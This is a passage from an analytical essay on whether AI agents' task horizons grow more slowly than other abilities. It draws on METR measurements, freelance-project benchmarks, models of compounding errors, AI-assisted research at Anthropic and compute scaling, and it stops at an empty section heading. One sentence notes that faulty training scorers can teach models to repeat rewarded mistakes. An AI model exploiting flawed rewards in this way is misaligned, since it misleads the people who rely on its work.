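The smaller ratios hold up better. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, which implies a 50 per cent horizon of about 33 hours, not far from METR's working week. Replacing the ECI with METR's own measurements would leave that gap about the same size.

Anthropic has not published comparable data, so nobody outside the company can test whether its agents do much better on real work. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. The share can also rise because staff hand over more work, so it can't be converted into a horizon.

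METR had much better access to Anthropic's data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the 1.9-fold speed-up (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) in benchmark progress there. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

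Grendel1209 counters that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so if AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI. Anthropic's lead is also an implausible explanation for the whole 33-fold gap. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at four months per doubling, and no public comparison suggests that Anthropic is that far ahead.

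The difference between newcomers' and insiders' times could explain more of the 33-fold gap than any of these replies except impossible tasks. If METR's hours are 5 to 18 times longer than OpenAI's for the same work, the gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Like a constant share of impossible tasks, this would affect the level but not the rate of improvement.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, including animations, product designs, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's original instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client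 would consider the agent's work at least as good.

When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, an increase of 3.3 in log-odds over 13 months. With METR's slope, that would be five and a half doublings of the time horizon, or one every 2.4 months. There is no strong reason to think METR's slope applies to animation and architecture, but even a slope twice as steep would give a doubling time of 4.7 months.

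The starting point is uncertain, because 2.5 per cent of 240 projects is only six. A true rate of 5 per cent could have produced that result by chance, and starting from 5 per cent gives a doubling time of three months with METR's slope. The doubling time also depends on where the series ends. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 per cent in Anthropic's own comparison, so ending the series one model earlier would give a doubling time of a little over three months. The tie is also evidence against Anthropic having been far ahead of OpenAI before Fable 5.2.

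Agents still perform at a lower level on these projects than on METR's software tasks. If METR's slope applies, a score of 41.3 per cent implies a horizon of about eight hours, compared with a working week for software. But agents are improving at least about as fast on these projects, and probably faster. This is hard to reconcile with the view that agents improve quickly only on work that a program can check, since no program checks whether an animation is as good as a professional's.

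The projects leave out a lot of what makes jobs difficult. Each one has fixed instructions and ends with something to hand over. The agent doesn't have to negotiate with a client whose demands keep changing, manage a team or decide which project is worth doing. The work is also fairly easy for a person to check, even though it is hard for a program. Evaluators can judge a finished animation by watching it, for example.

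### Tasks that need judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks where even people may find it hard to agree on the quality of the work. In one, models had to design new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing such tests is part of METR's own job, and an AI would need to do it well to take over AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

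A count of zero can't show whether the designs are getting better. Graded verdicts are more informative. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The staff presumably had a higher standard for calling a design useful than for letting it pass the bar. Models have clearly improved, though they are still at a lower level here than in software. We can't tell whether going from clearly below a bar to slightly above it in a year is faster or slower than the tenfold growth in software horizons.

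In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This task requires hardly any agency, since the model only reads an argument and gives it a score. Models can work for the equivalent of days on software, which requires a great deal of agency but lets them check their own results. METR's results therefore seem to divide between work that is easy to check and work that isn't, with agentic tasks in both groups.

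One plausible reason is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs millions of scores. A program can supply them for code or mathematics, but not for choosing a research direction, which may take a year to prove right or wrong. Human judges can score some of the work that programs can't, as in the Remote Labor Index, but they are slow and expensive and may disagree.

Interviews with OpenAI's researchers fit the same pattern. The Rundown AI reports that they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about low-quality output. They said people came up with the ideas they were asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That suggests improvement from one model to the next, but a few recollections are not enough to estimate how fast.

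Despite these complaints, the researchers clearly find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. Agents that lack good judgment can still save a lot of time if somebody else decides what is worth doing and checks the results.

Checking the work can itself become a large job. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can verify. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Mathematicians can agree on what counts as a sign error, but people may not discover a mistake in a research plan or business strategy until they have spent months acting on it.

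Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluations, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. One way to make progress would be to have the same reviewers score a mix of designs from old models, new models and people, without knowing who made each one. Reviewers' standards tend to rise as they see better work, so scoring each generation of models separately can make real improvement look like stagnation.

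## How small errors add up over long tasks

An agent that works for hours takes hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. Over that many steps, a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly raise the chance of success. Agents can therefore improve faster than the skills they rely on, although people often cite the buildup of errors as a reason why agents will lag behind models that only answer questions.

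Suppose that an agent makes a fatal mistake on each step with probability ε, that the steps are independent, and that it never recovers. Its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − ε)^n

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the 50 per cent horizon, measured in steps:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

Reducing the error rate per step from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the horizon from 69 steps to 693. Accuracy on a single step rises by less than one percentage point, but the agent can complete tasks ten times as long.

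*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. If each new model halves the error rate, scores on one-step questions might go from 99 to 99.5 and then 99.75 per cent, which looks like a plateau, while the horizon doubles each time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a much gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions on a 2023 slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Any fixed error rate makes success very unlikely on a long enough task, but that rate can fall.

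### From error rates to growth rates

Suppose that the error rate falls as a power of training compute, C:

ε = a × C^(−b)

The horizon is then

n ≈ (0.69 / a) × C^b

so it rises with the same exponent, b. As long as compute grows exponentially, the horizon does too. A small b means a long doubling time, but not a lengthening one. Compounding errors therefore don't make growth subexponential by themselves.

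A floor under the error rate would. Suppose that some part of the error, f, remains however much compute developers add:

ε = f + a × C^(−b)

The horizon then levels off at 0.69/f steps. The table compares an agent with no floor to one with a floor of 0.1 per cent. The part of the error that compute can remove halves from each row to the next.

| Halvings | Error rate, no floor | Horizon in steps | Error rate, 0.1% floor | Horizon in steps |
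|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 43 | 1.7% | 40 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 86 | 0.9% | 77 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 173 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 346 | 0.3% | 231 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 693 | 0.2% | 346 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 1,386 | 0.15% | 462 |
| 6 | 0.025% | 2,772 | 0.125% | 554 |

With the floor, the first halving nearly doubles the horizon, but the sixth adds only a fifth, and the horizon can never exceed 693 steps, however much compute is used. If compute grows exponentially, the horizon follows the same S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. An error floor would explain the kind of plateau they predicted, although their ceiling turned out to be far too low. As with any S-shaped curve, the plateau would be hard to predict from early data.

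Several things could cause a floor. Some instructions are ambiguous enough that even a perfect reader would sometimes guess wrong. The agent may need information that nobody wrote down, and websites and tools sometimes fail at random. These problems would hold people back as well. Faulty scoring during training could also cause a floor, especially in work that is hard to check. If the scorer rewards a certain kind of mistake, more training makes the model more likely to repeat it.

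### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work that the task would take a person:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50 per cent horizon, which Ord calls a half-life by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

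The model predicts that the 50 per cent horizon should be 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322. In METR's data, Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly five times as long, with a range of four to six. Ord considered the ratio of four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15, close enough given the noise. But noise is a less convincing explanation when the ratios for other AI models are also too high.

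On research tasks inside OpenAI, success also falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In October 2026, agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate on tasks twice as long would be the square of that, or 21 per cent, but it was 35 per cent. The same calculation for March predicts 5 per cent, and the actual figure was 13 per cent.

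Ord's model does correctly predict that the 50 per cent and 80 per cent success horizons grow at the same rate, because in the model halving the failure rate doubles every horizon. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 and 204 days respectively. However, any curve that keeps its shape as AI improves would give the same result.

### Whether failures become rarer during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive. It adds one constant, k, to Ord's formula:

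p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. A value of 0.7 produces the fivefold ratio that METR found. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

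People had a k of about 0.37, which might mean they are better at correcting their mistakes. But the human data combine people of different ability, which can lower k by itself.

The same problem affects the models' results, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It succeeds at 58 per cent of one-hour tasks and 45 per cent of two-hour tasks. If its failure rate were the same on all tasks, it would succeed at only 34 per cent of the two-hour tasks. Its failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

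Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such mixing could account for the whole effect. When the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it usually is in METR's data, a mixture of tasks can produce METR's entire curve even if the failure rate on each task is constant or rises.

Repeated runs give more information because two runs on the same task face the same difficulty. If failure rates are constant, two runs should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In METR's newer data, Zhao found that both runs succeeded more often than this for nine of ten leading models, which would mean that failure rates rise during a task. But the result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times.

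It also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 when another 24 steps followed. Most of the difference came from having to look up numbers in longer lists. Success rates on whole tasks are usually not enough to distinguish this effect from an agent becoming less reliable as it works.

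The shape of the decline differs across other controlled tests. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks such as long addition stays close to 100 per cent up to a certain length and then drops, which independent errors can't explain. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that average success across ten models fell from 76 per cent on short tasks to 51 per cent on long ones, then levelled off at 52 per cent on very long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third. Most of the models in that study were old or small, and some of its projections contradict its own formula. For example, it projects 42 per cent success over eight steps at 61 per cent reliability per step, but the formula gives 2 per cent.

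This disagreement matters less for long-run growth than it might seem. Suppose that the expected number of fatal errors in n steps is ε × n^k. The horizon is then

n = (0.69 / ε)^(1/k)

and if ε falls as C^(−b), the horizon rises as C^(b/k). When k is 2, the horizon takes twice as long to double as it does when k is 1. When k is 0.7, it takes 30 per cent less time. Growth is exponential in both cases. Raju and Netrapalli's formula has the same property, because accuracy depends on a noise rate multiplied by the square of the task's length. Cutting the noise to a quarter therefore doubles the length a model can handle.

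Growth would slow if k kept rising from one generation of models to the next. Hamilton found no relationship between k and model size, and Ord notes that k has changed little over the years while overall failure rates have dropped.

The curve's shape matters much more for work that requires high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies, though the two fit the data about equally well.

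### Errors that lead to more errors

To find out why long runs fail, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish, though each family had at most four sizes.

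Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues investigated this by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varying how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect even on turn 100, but the more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did on that turn. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, and after many mistakes, another mistake fits the pattern.

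Making models larger didn't stop earlier mistakes from reducing later accuracy. But versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. A change in training method can therefore remove a source of error that might look like an error floor to someone who considered only model size.

Reasoning also made much longer calculations possible. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99 per cent of them and Gemini on 99.81 per cent. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps.

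The task is artificial, and the scoring treats any mistake as fatal. Agents doing real work can often go back and fix things.

### Recovery and checking

If an agent fixes a share r of its errors before they do lasting harm, only the remaining errors count:

n ≈ 0.69 / (ε × (1 − r))

Catching nine in ten errors lengthens the horizon as much as making one-tenth as many errors. If the error rate can't fall below some minimum, catching nine in ten would also raise the maximum horizon, from 693 steps to about 6,900 in the earlier example.

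Agents have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,403 errors that agents made while using computers and websites. The agents recovered without help from 55 per cent of their errors on general computer tasks and 33 per cent on web tasks, typically within two or three steps.

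On the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent, so the share left uncorrected fell from 54.4 to 34.1 per cent. By the formula above, this would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.6 even if the newer model made as many errors. That is about two-thirds of a doubling between models released seven months apart.

Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60 per cent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18 per cent when they recovered from some and 21 per cent when they recovered from none. This fits the idea that one uncorrected error is often enough to make a task fail, though harder tasks probably also cause more errors that are difficult to fix.

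Small models are much worse at recovery. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19 per cent of its wrong steps on two sets of multi-turn tasks, and proposes training models specifically on examples of recovery.

More capable models aren't always better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, reports a widely cited finding that models can't reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback, though it also lists later papers that argue for some ability to do so under narrower conditions. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 was right 66 per cent of the time and corrected 26.8 per cent of its errors. The strongest model was right 94 per cent of the time but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to notice. After corrections, about 5 per cent of its answers were still wrong,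 compared with 25 per cent for GPT-3.5.

Asking models to check themselves has had mixed results too. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total on every turn, some did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Others made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

An outside check is more useful because it can stop errors from accumulating. *Agent Economics* (2026) applies Ord's original model to an agent with a half-life of five hours. The agent has a 3.6 per cent chance of completing a 24-hour task, so it would need about 28 attempts on average, or some 670 hours of work. If somebody checks the work every three hours and has the agent redo any part that fails, each part takes 1.5 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 36 hours of work.

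This assumes that the task divides cleanly and that checking is free and perfect. The author's follow-up, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, treats the cost of checking as the main constraint. Imperfect checks also limit how much the horizon can grow. A check that misses one error in 20 can lengthen it at most 20-fold.

Agents have longer horizons on software than on work that requires judgment, perhaps partly because they can check software by running tests after every change.

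### Tasks with one very hard step

Real tasks aren't the chains of equal, independent steps that all these formulas describe. A task may consist of a thousand routine edits or depend on a single insight. The time a task takes a human is also only a rough guide to the number of steps, since METR warns that a time horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work independently.

METR's repeated runs support this objection, because an agent's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. If random slips caused most failures, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on a task would succeed in some runs and fail in others. Instead, many failures seem to come from something in the task that the agent can't do, or from a mistake it makes every time.

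The formula can accommodate steps of unequal difficulty. If step i has an error rate of εᵢ, given that the earlier steps went well, the chance of success is

(1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ)

Suppose a task has 100 routine steps that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time and one hard step that fails 30 per cent of the time. The agent would complete the task 63 per cent of the time. Eliminating every error on the routine steps would raise that to only 70 per cent, while halving the failure rate on the hard step would raise it to 77 per cent.

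Growth in the horizon therefore depends on what longer tasks contain. If a month-long project mostly involves the same kinds of work as a day-long one, a steady fall in error rates will produce exponential growth. If it also requires new abilities, such as choosing a direction without feedback, the horizon could stall even while error rates on familiar steps keep falling. Growth could then be subexponential even if no particular step has an error floor.

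Neither problem has visibly slowed progress in software. Horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to about a working week, roughly sixteen doublings, and recent doublings have been faster than early ones. If the ceiling were only two or three times the present horizon, growth should already have slowed considerably, unless better training methods made up the difference. There is no comparable record for work that is hard to check, where errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

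## Whether agency gains less from compute and data

The last premise of the argument is that agency gains less from each extra unit of compute or data than knowledge and reasoning do. Every doubling time so far measures progress over time, not per unit of input. Slow progress over time could mean that agency gains less from each unit, but it could also mean that developers put less compute and data into it.

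### What else changes with the calendar

Developers of language models have increased nearly every input at once. They have hired researchers, run more experiments, found more efficient training methods, built more environments for agents to practise in, and let models use more compute on each task. The money to pay for this has grown faster each year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

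Some of these changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning (RL), greater use of inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, around the time that progress sped up. One of its four measures, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that models may have improved more slowly under these restrictions because recent RL training had not focused on such conditions.

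An invented example shows how much this can matter. In both domains, the time horizon rises as the square root of effective compute, which is training compute times the efficiency of the training methods.

| | Coding agent | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training compute a year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Doublings of efficiency a year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doublings of effective compute a year | 3 | 1 |
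| Scaling exponent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doublings of the horizon a year | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubling time | 8 months | 24 months |

The robot improves a third as fast as the coding agent, although it gains just as much from each doubling of effective compute. Two systems can also improve at the same rate while gaining different amounts from compute. If the coding agent's exponent were one-sixth, both horizons would double every 24 months, even though the robot's returns to compute would be three times the coding agent's. So METR's finding that computer use improved about as fast as mathematics doesn't prove that the two gain equally from compute.

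### AI's help with its own research

AI now also contributes to research, which makes it harder to tell how much progress comes from compute. The most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found a roughly twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

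The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models that METR examined don't fit this pattern.

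If METR is right, the same growth in training compute now comes with about twice as much progress as before, mostly because research has become faster. A scaling exponent estimated from those dates would therefore make it look as if returns on compute had doubled.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster AI research would have to go to double the pace of progress without faster growth in compute. If compute and better methods each contribute two doublings of effective compute a year, raising the total from four to eight requires better methods to contribute six, three times as many as before. Research labour would have to increase by more than that, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas and the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra puts the necessary increase at roughly tenfold but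 stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

Compute could still explain much of the acceleration by another route. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

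Quadrupling labour alone would make software progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and experiments would make it four times as fast. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra experiments, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

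AI assistance is also unlikely to help every domain equally. An agent can test a new way of training coding models within hours, but a car company still has to drive many miles to find out whether its software is safe. Coding agents could therefore pull further ahead of self-driving cars even if both gained equally from compute.

### What happens to horizons if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that connects METR's trend to compute. It starts with the formula

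H = F(A × C)

where H is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F is a function that the data have to determine. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute of their own, E. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Here λ reflects how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments take constant shares of all research compute, then

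growth rate of H = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

The parameter k is the scaling exponent when algorithms stay the same. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that k was constant, which makes F a power law. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They then combined the model with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay is longer at 80 per cent reliability, at seven years, because the 80 per cent horizon is further behind and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

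The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. Adding human researchers changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference, but the model excludes them by assumption. METR's assessment suggests that they already matter, although if Tadepalli is right about experiments, total research compute remains an important limit.

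*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes a separate model of what would happen if compute and the number of human researchers stopped growing. AI could keep research accelerating only if it took over new research tasks fast enough and also did enough extra work with each unit of inference compute. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. If either return is below the threshold, the growth rate falls and progress becomes subexponential. The return on compute efficiency is closer to the threshold of 1, with an estimate of 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). So AI progress may well become subexponential if inputs stop growing, but in this model the slowdown would affect AI technology as a whole, including its exam results.

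### Why two smooth trends can't identify the cause

Suppose compute quadruples every year while the horizon doubles every seven months. Compute then doubles twice a year, and the horizon doubles 1.71 times. All of the following explanations fit those trends exactly.

| Scaling exponent | Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year |
|---|---|
| 0.86 | None |
| 0.45 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.30 | 13-fold |

More years of the same two trends wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because the trends would be the same straight lines under every row. But if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would stop growing under the first row and still double about every 11 months under the third. Comparing driving and software would require a separate table like this for each domain.

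To get around this problem, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama models on METR's agentic tasks and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of science questions.

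A single exponent of about 0.45 fitted both families well, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8 on both agentic software tasks and exam questions. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for some models' inefficient balance of size and data, and allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The single exponent explained 95 per cent of the variation in horizons that remained.

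This is the most direct evidence available on the fourth premise, and it counts against the premise, but it is limited. The Llama family has only three sizes, the study tested them less carefully than METR usually does, and agentic tasks and exams were tested on different model families. Results from a family with more sizes, tested on both kinds of task, would be much more convincing. The exponent is also too uncertain to establish how fast algorithms improved. The central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

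The horizons also rose less steeply among the largest models. A curve whose exponent falls as compute grows explained 97 per cent of the variation. If the exponent kept falling towards zero, this would be subexponential scaling in the strong sense, with each doubling of compute eventually bringing almost no proportional gain. With this curve, a slowdown in compute delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two, but recent models had reached about a week by November 2026, before any slowdown. The curve also pools the agentic tasks with the exam questions, so it is not evidence that returns fall faster for agents.

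### Early experiments with game-playing agents

Unlike a trend over time, an experiment can vary compute while keeping the training method the same. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents from scratch on three simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a handwritten-digit labelling task. They used models of many sizes and recorded how performance changed during training.

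Game scores are a poor measure for this purpose. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues instead defined an agent's "intrinsic performance", I, as the least compute that any of their models would need to reach the same score. They found that

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

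N is the size of the model, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula has the same form as a well-known scaling law for language models.

It also shows how a lack of data can look like poor returns on compute. If developers keep enlarging the model while E stays the same, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't change, so performance levels off. In a domain with few recorded actions, extra compute could therefore seem almost useless, even though increasing compute and data together would help as much as in other domains.

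The best model size for a given amount of compute also followed a power law. Its exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the video games, about 0.76 for Dota 2 and between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits. Earlier studies of language models had found 0.50 and 0.73. These exponents describe how to divide compute between a larger model and longer training. They don't measure how much better an agent becomes, since intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute.

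One of the games, CoinRun, does show the gain, because the agent either collects the coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.40 in the easy version and −0.48 in the hard one. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the ratio to 40 per cent of its previous value in the easy version and 33 per cent in the hard one, so the harder task didn't have worse returns. In Dota 2, skill also followed a power law until the highest levels, where progress was slower than the law predicted. Hilton and colleagues suspected that their models were approaching a maximum.

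They used the digit task to test whether longer delays between actions and their consequences make learning scale worse. They made the training algorithm treat each reward as though it might have come from any of a growing number of earlier actions, up to about 256. The number of interactions needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy was roughly

interactions = a + b × h

where h is the length of the delay. Once h is large, doubling it doubles the training required, but the exponent barely changes. This suggests that long tasks could be much more expensive to learn without having worse returns to scale. The experiment left out one of the hardest parts of long tasks, though. The agent never had to search for a successful strategy, because it got a reward for every correct label.

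Dota 2 and the digits had similar exponents, but a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. Anyone who compared the two after equal training might have wrongly thought that compute hardly helped on Dota 2.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extended these results to larger runs. They fitted scaling laws to small runs on StarPilot and on Craftax, a more demanding survival game. The laws accurately predicted performance in runs with up to 100 times as much compute, and the researchers used them to set a new record on Craftax. Agents can therefore improve predictably with compute on tasks that require long sequences of actions, at least when a simulator can supply endless practice.

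### Reinforcement learning in language models

Language models learn from RL under different conditions, since they already know a great deal before it starts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying how far this training can improve them. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems, from which they set aside 1,000 for testing. The share of test problems that the model solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

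R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. In one version of the recommended method, B was about 2, which means the model makes 80 per cent of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 94 per cent by four times and 98 per cent by eight times. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run predicted the next 50,000 well.

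Even the best method had a predicted maximum of 61 per cent, so the ceiling wasn't just a result of scores approaching 100 per cent. More compute for the same model, with the same data and method, would eventually have stopped helping.

Other changes lifted the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. Letting the model write longer chains of reasoning slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model outperformed the small one with one-sixth as much RL compute. The curve for one training run can flatten while successive models keep improving, because developers change their models and methods over the years.

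These plateaus came from mathematics, which is usually given as an example of fast progress, so they can't be evidence that agency in particular scales badly. Khatri and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics and programming together and found similar curves for both. They left the study of agents that take many steps in an environment to future research.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute increases tenfold. On average, both curves explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit them, so those data can't show whether the score will soon plateau. Predictions for twice as much compute were very reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning, because training on those tasks was noisier. Planning is closer to agency than mathematics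 is, but noisier results don't necessarily mean that it improves more slowly with compute.

Waymo's researchers found in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that driving models also improve with scale. The limit on the size of the model a car can run would therefore slow progress over time, even if the scaling law were as steep as it is for text.

### Why agency might still scale worse

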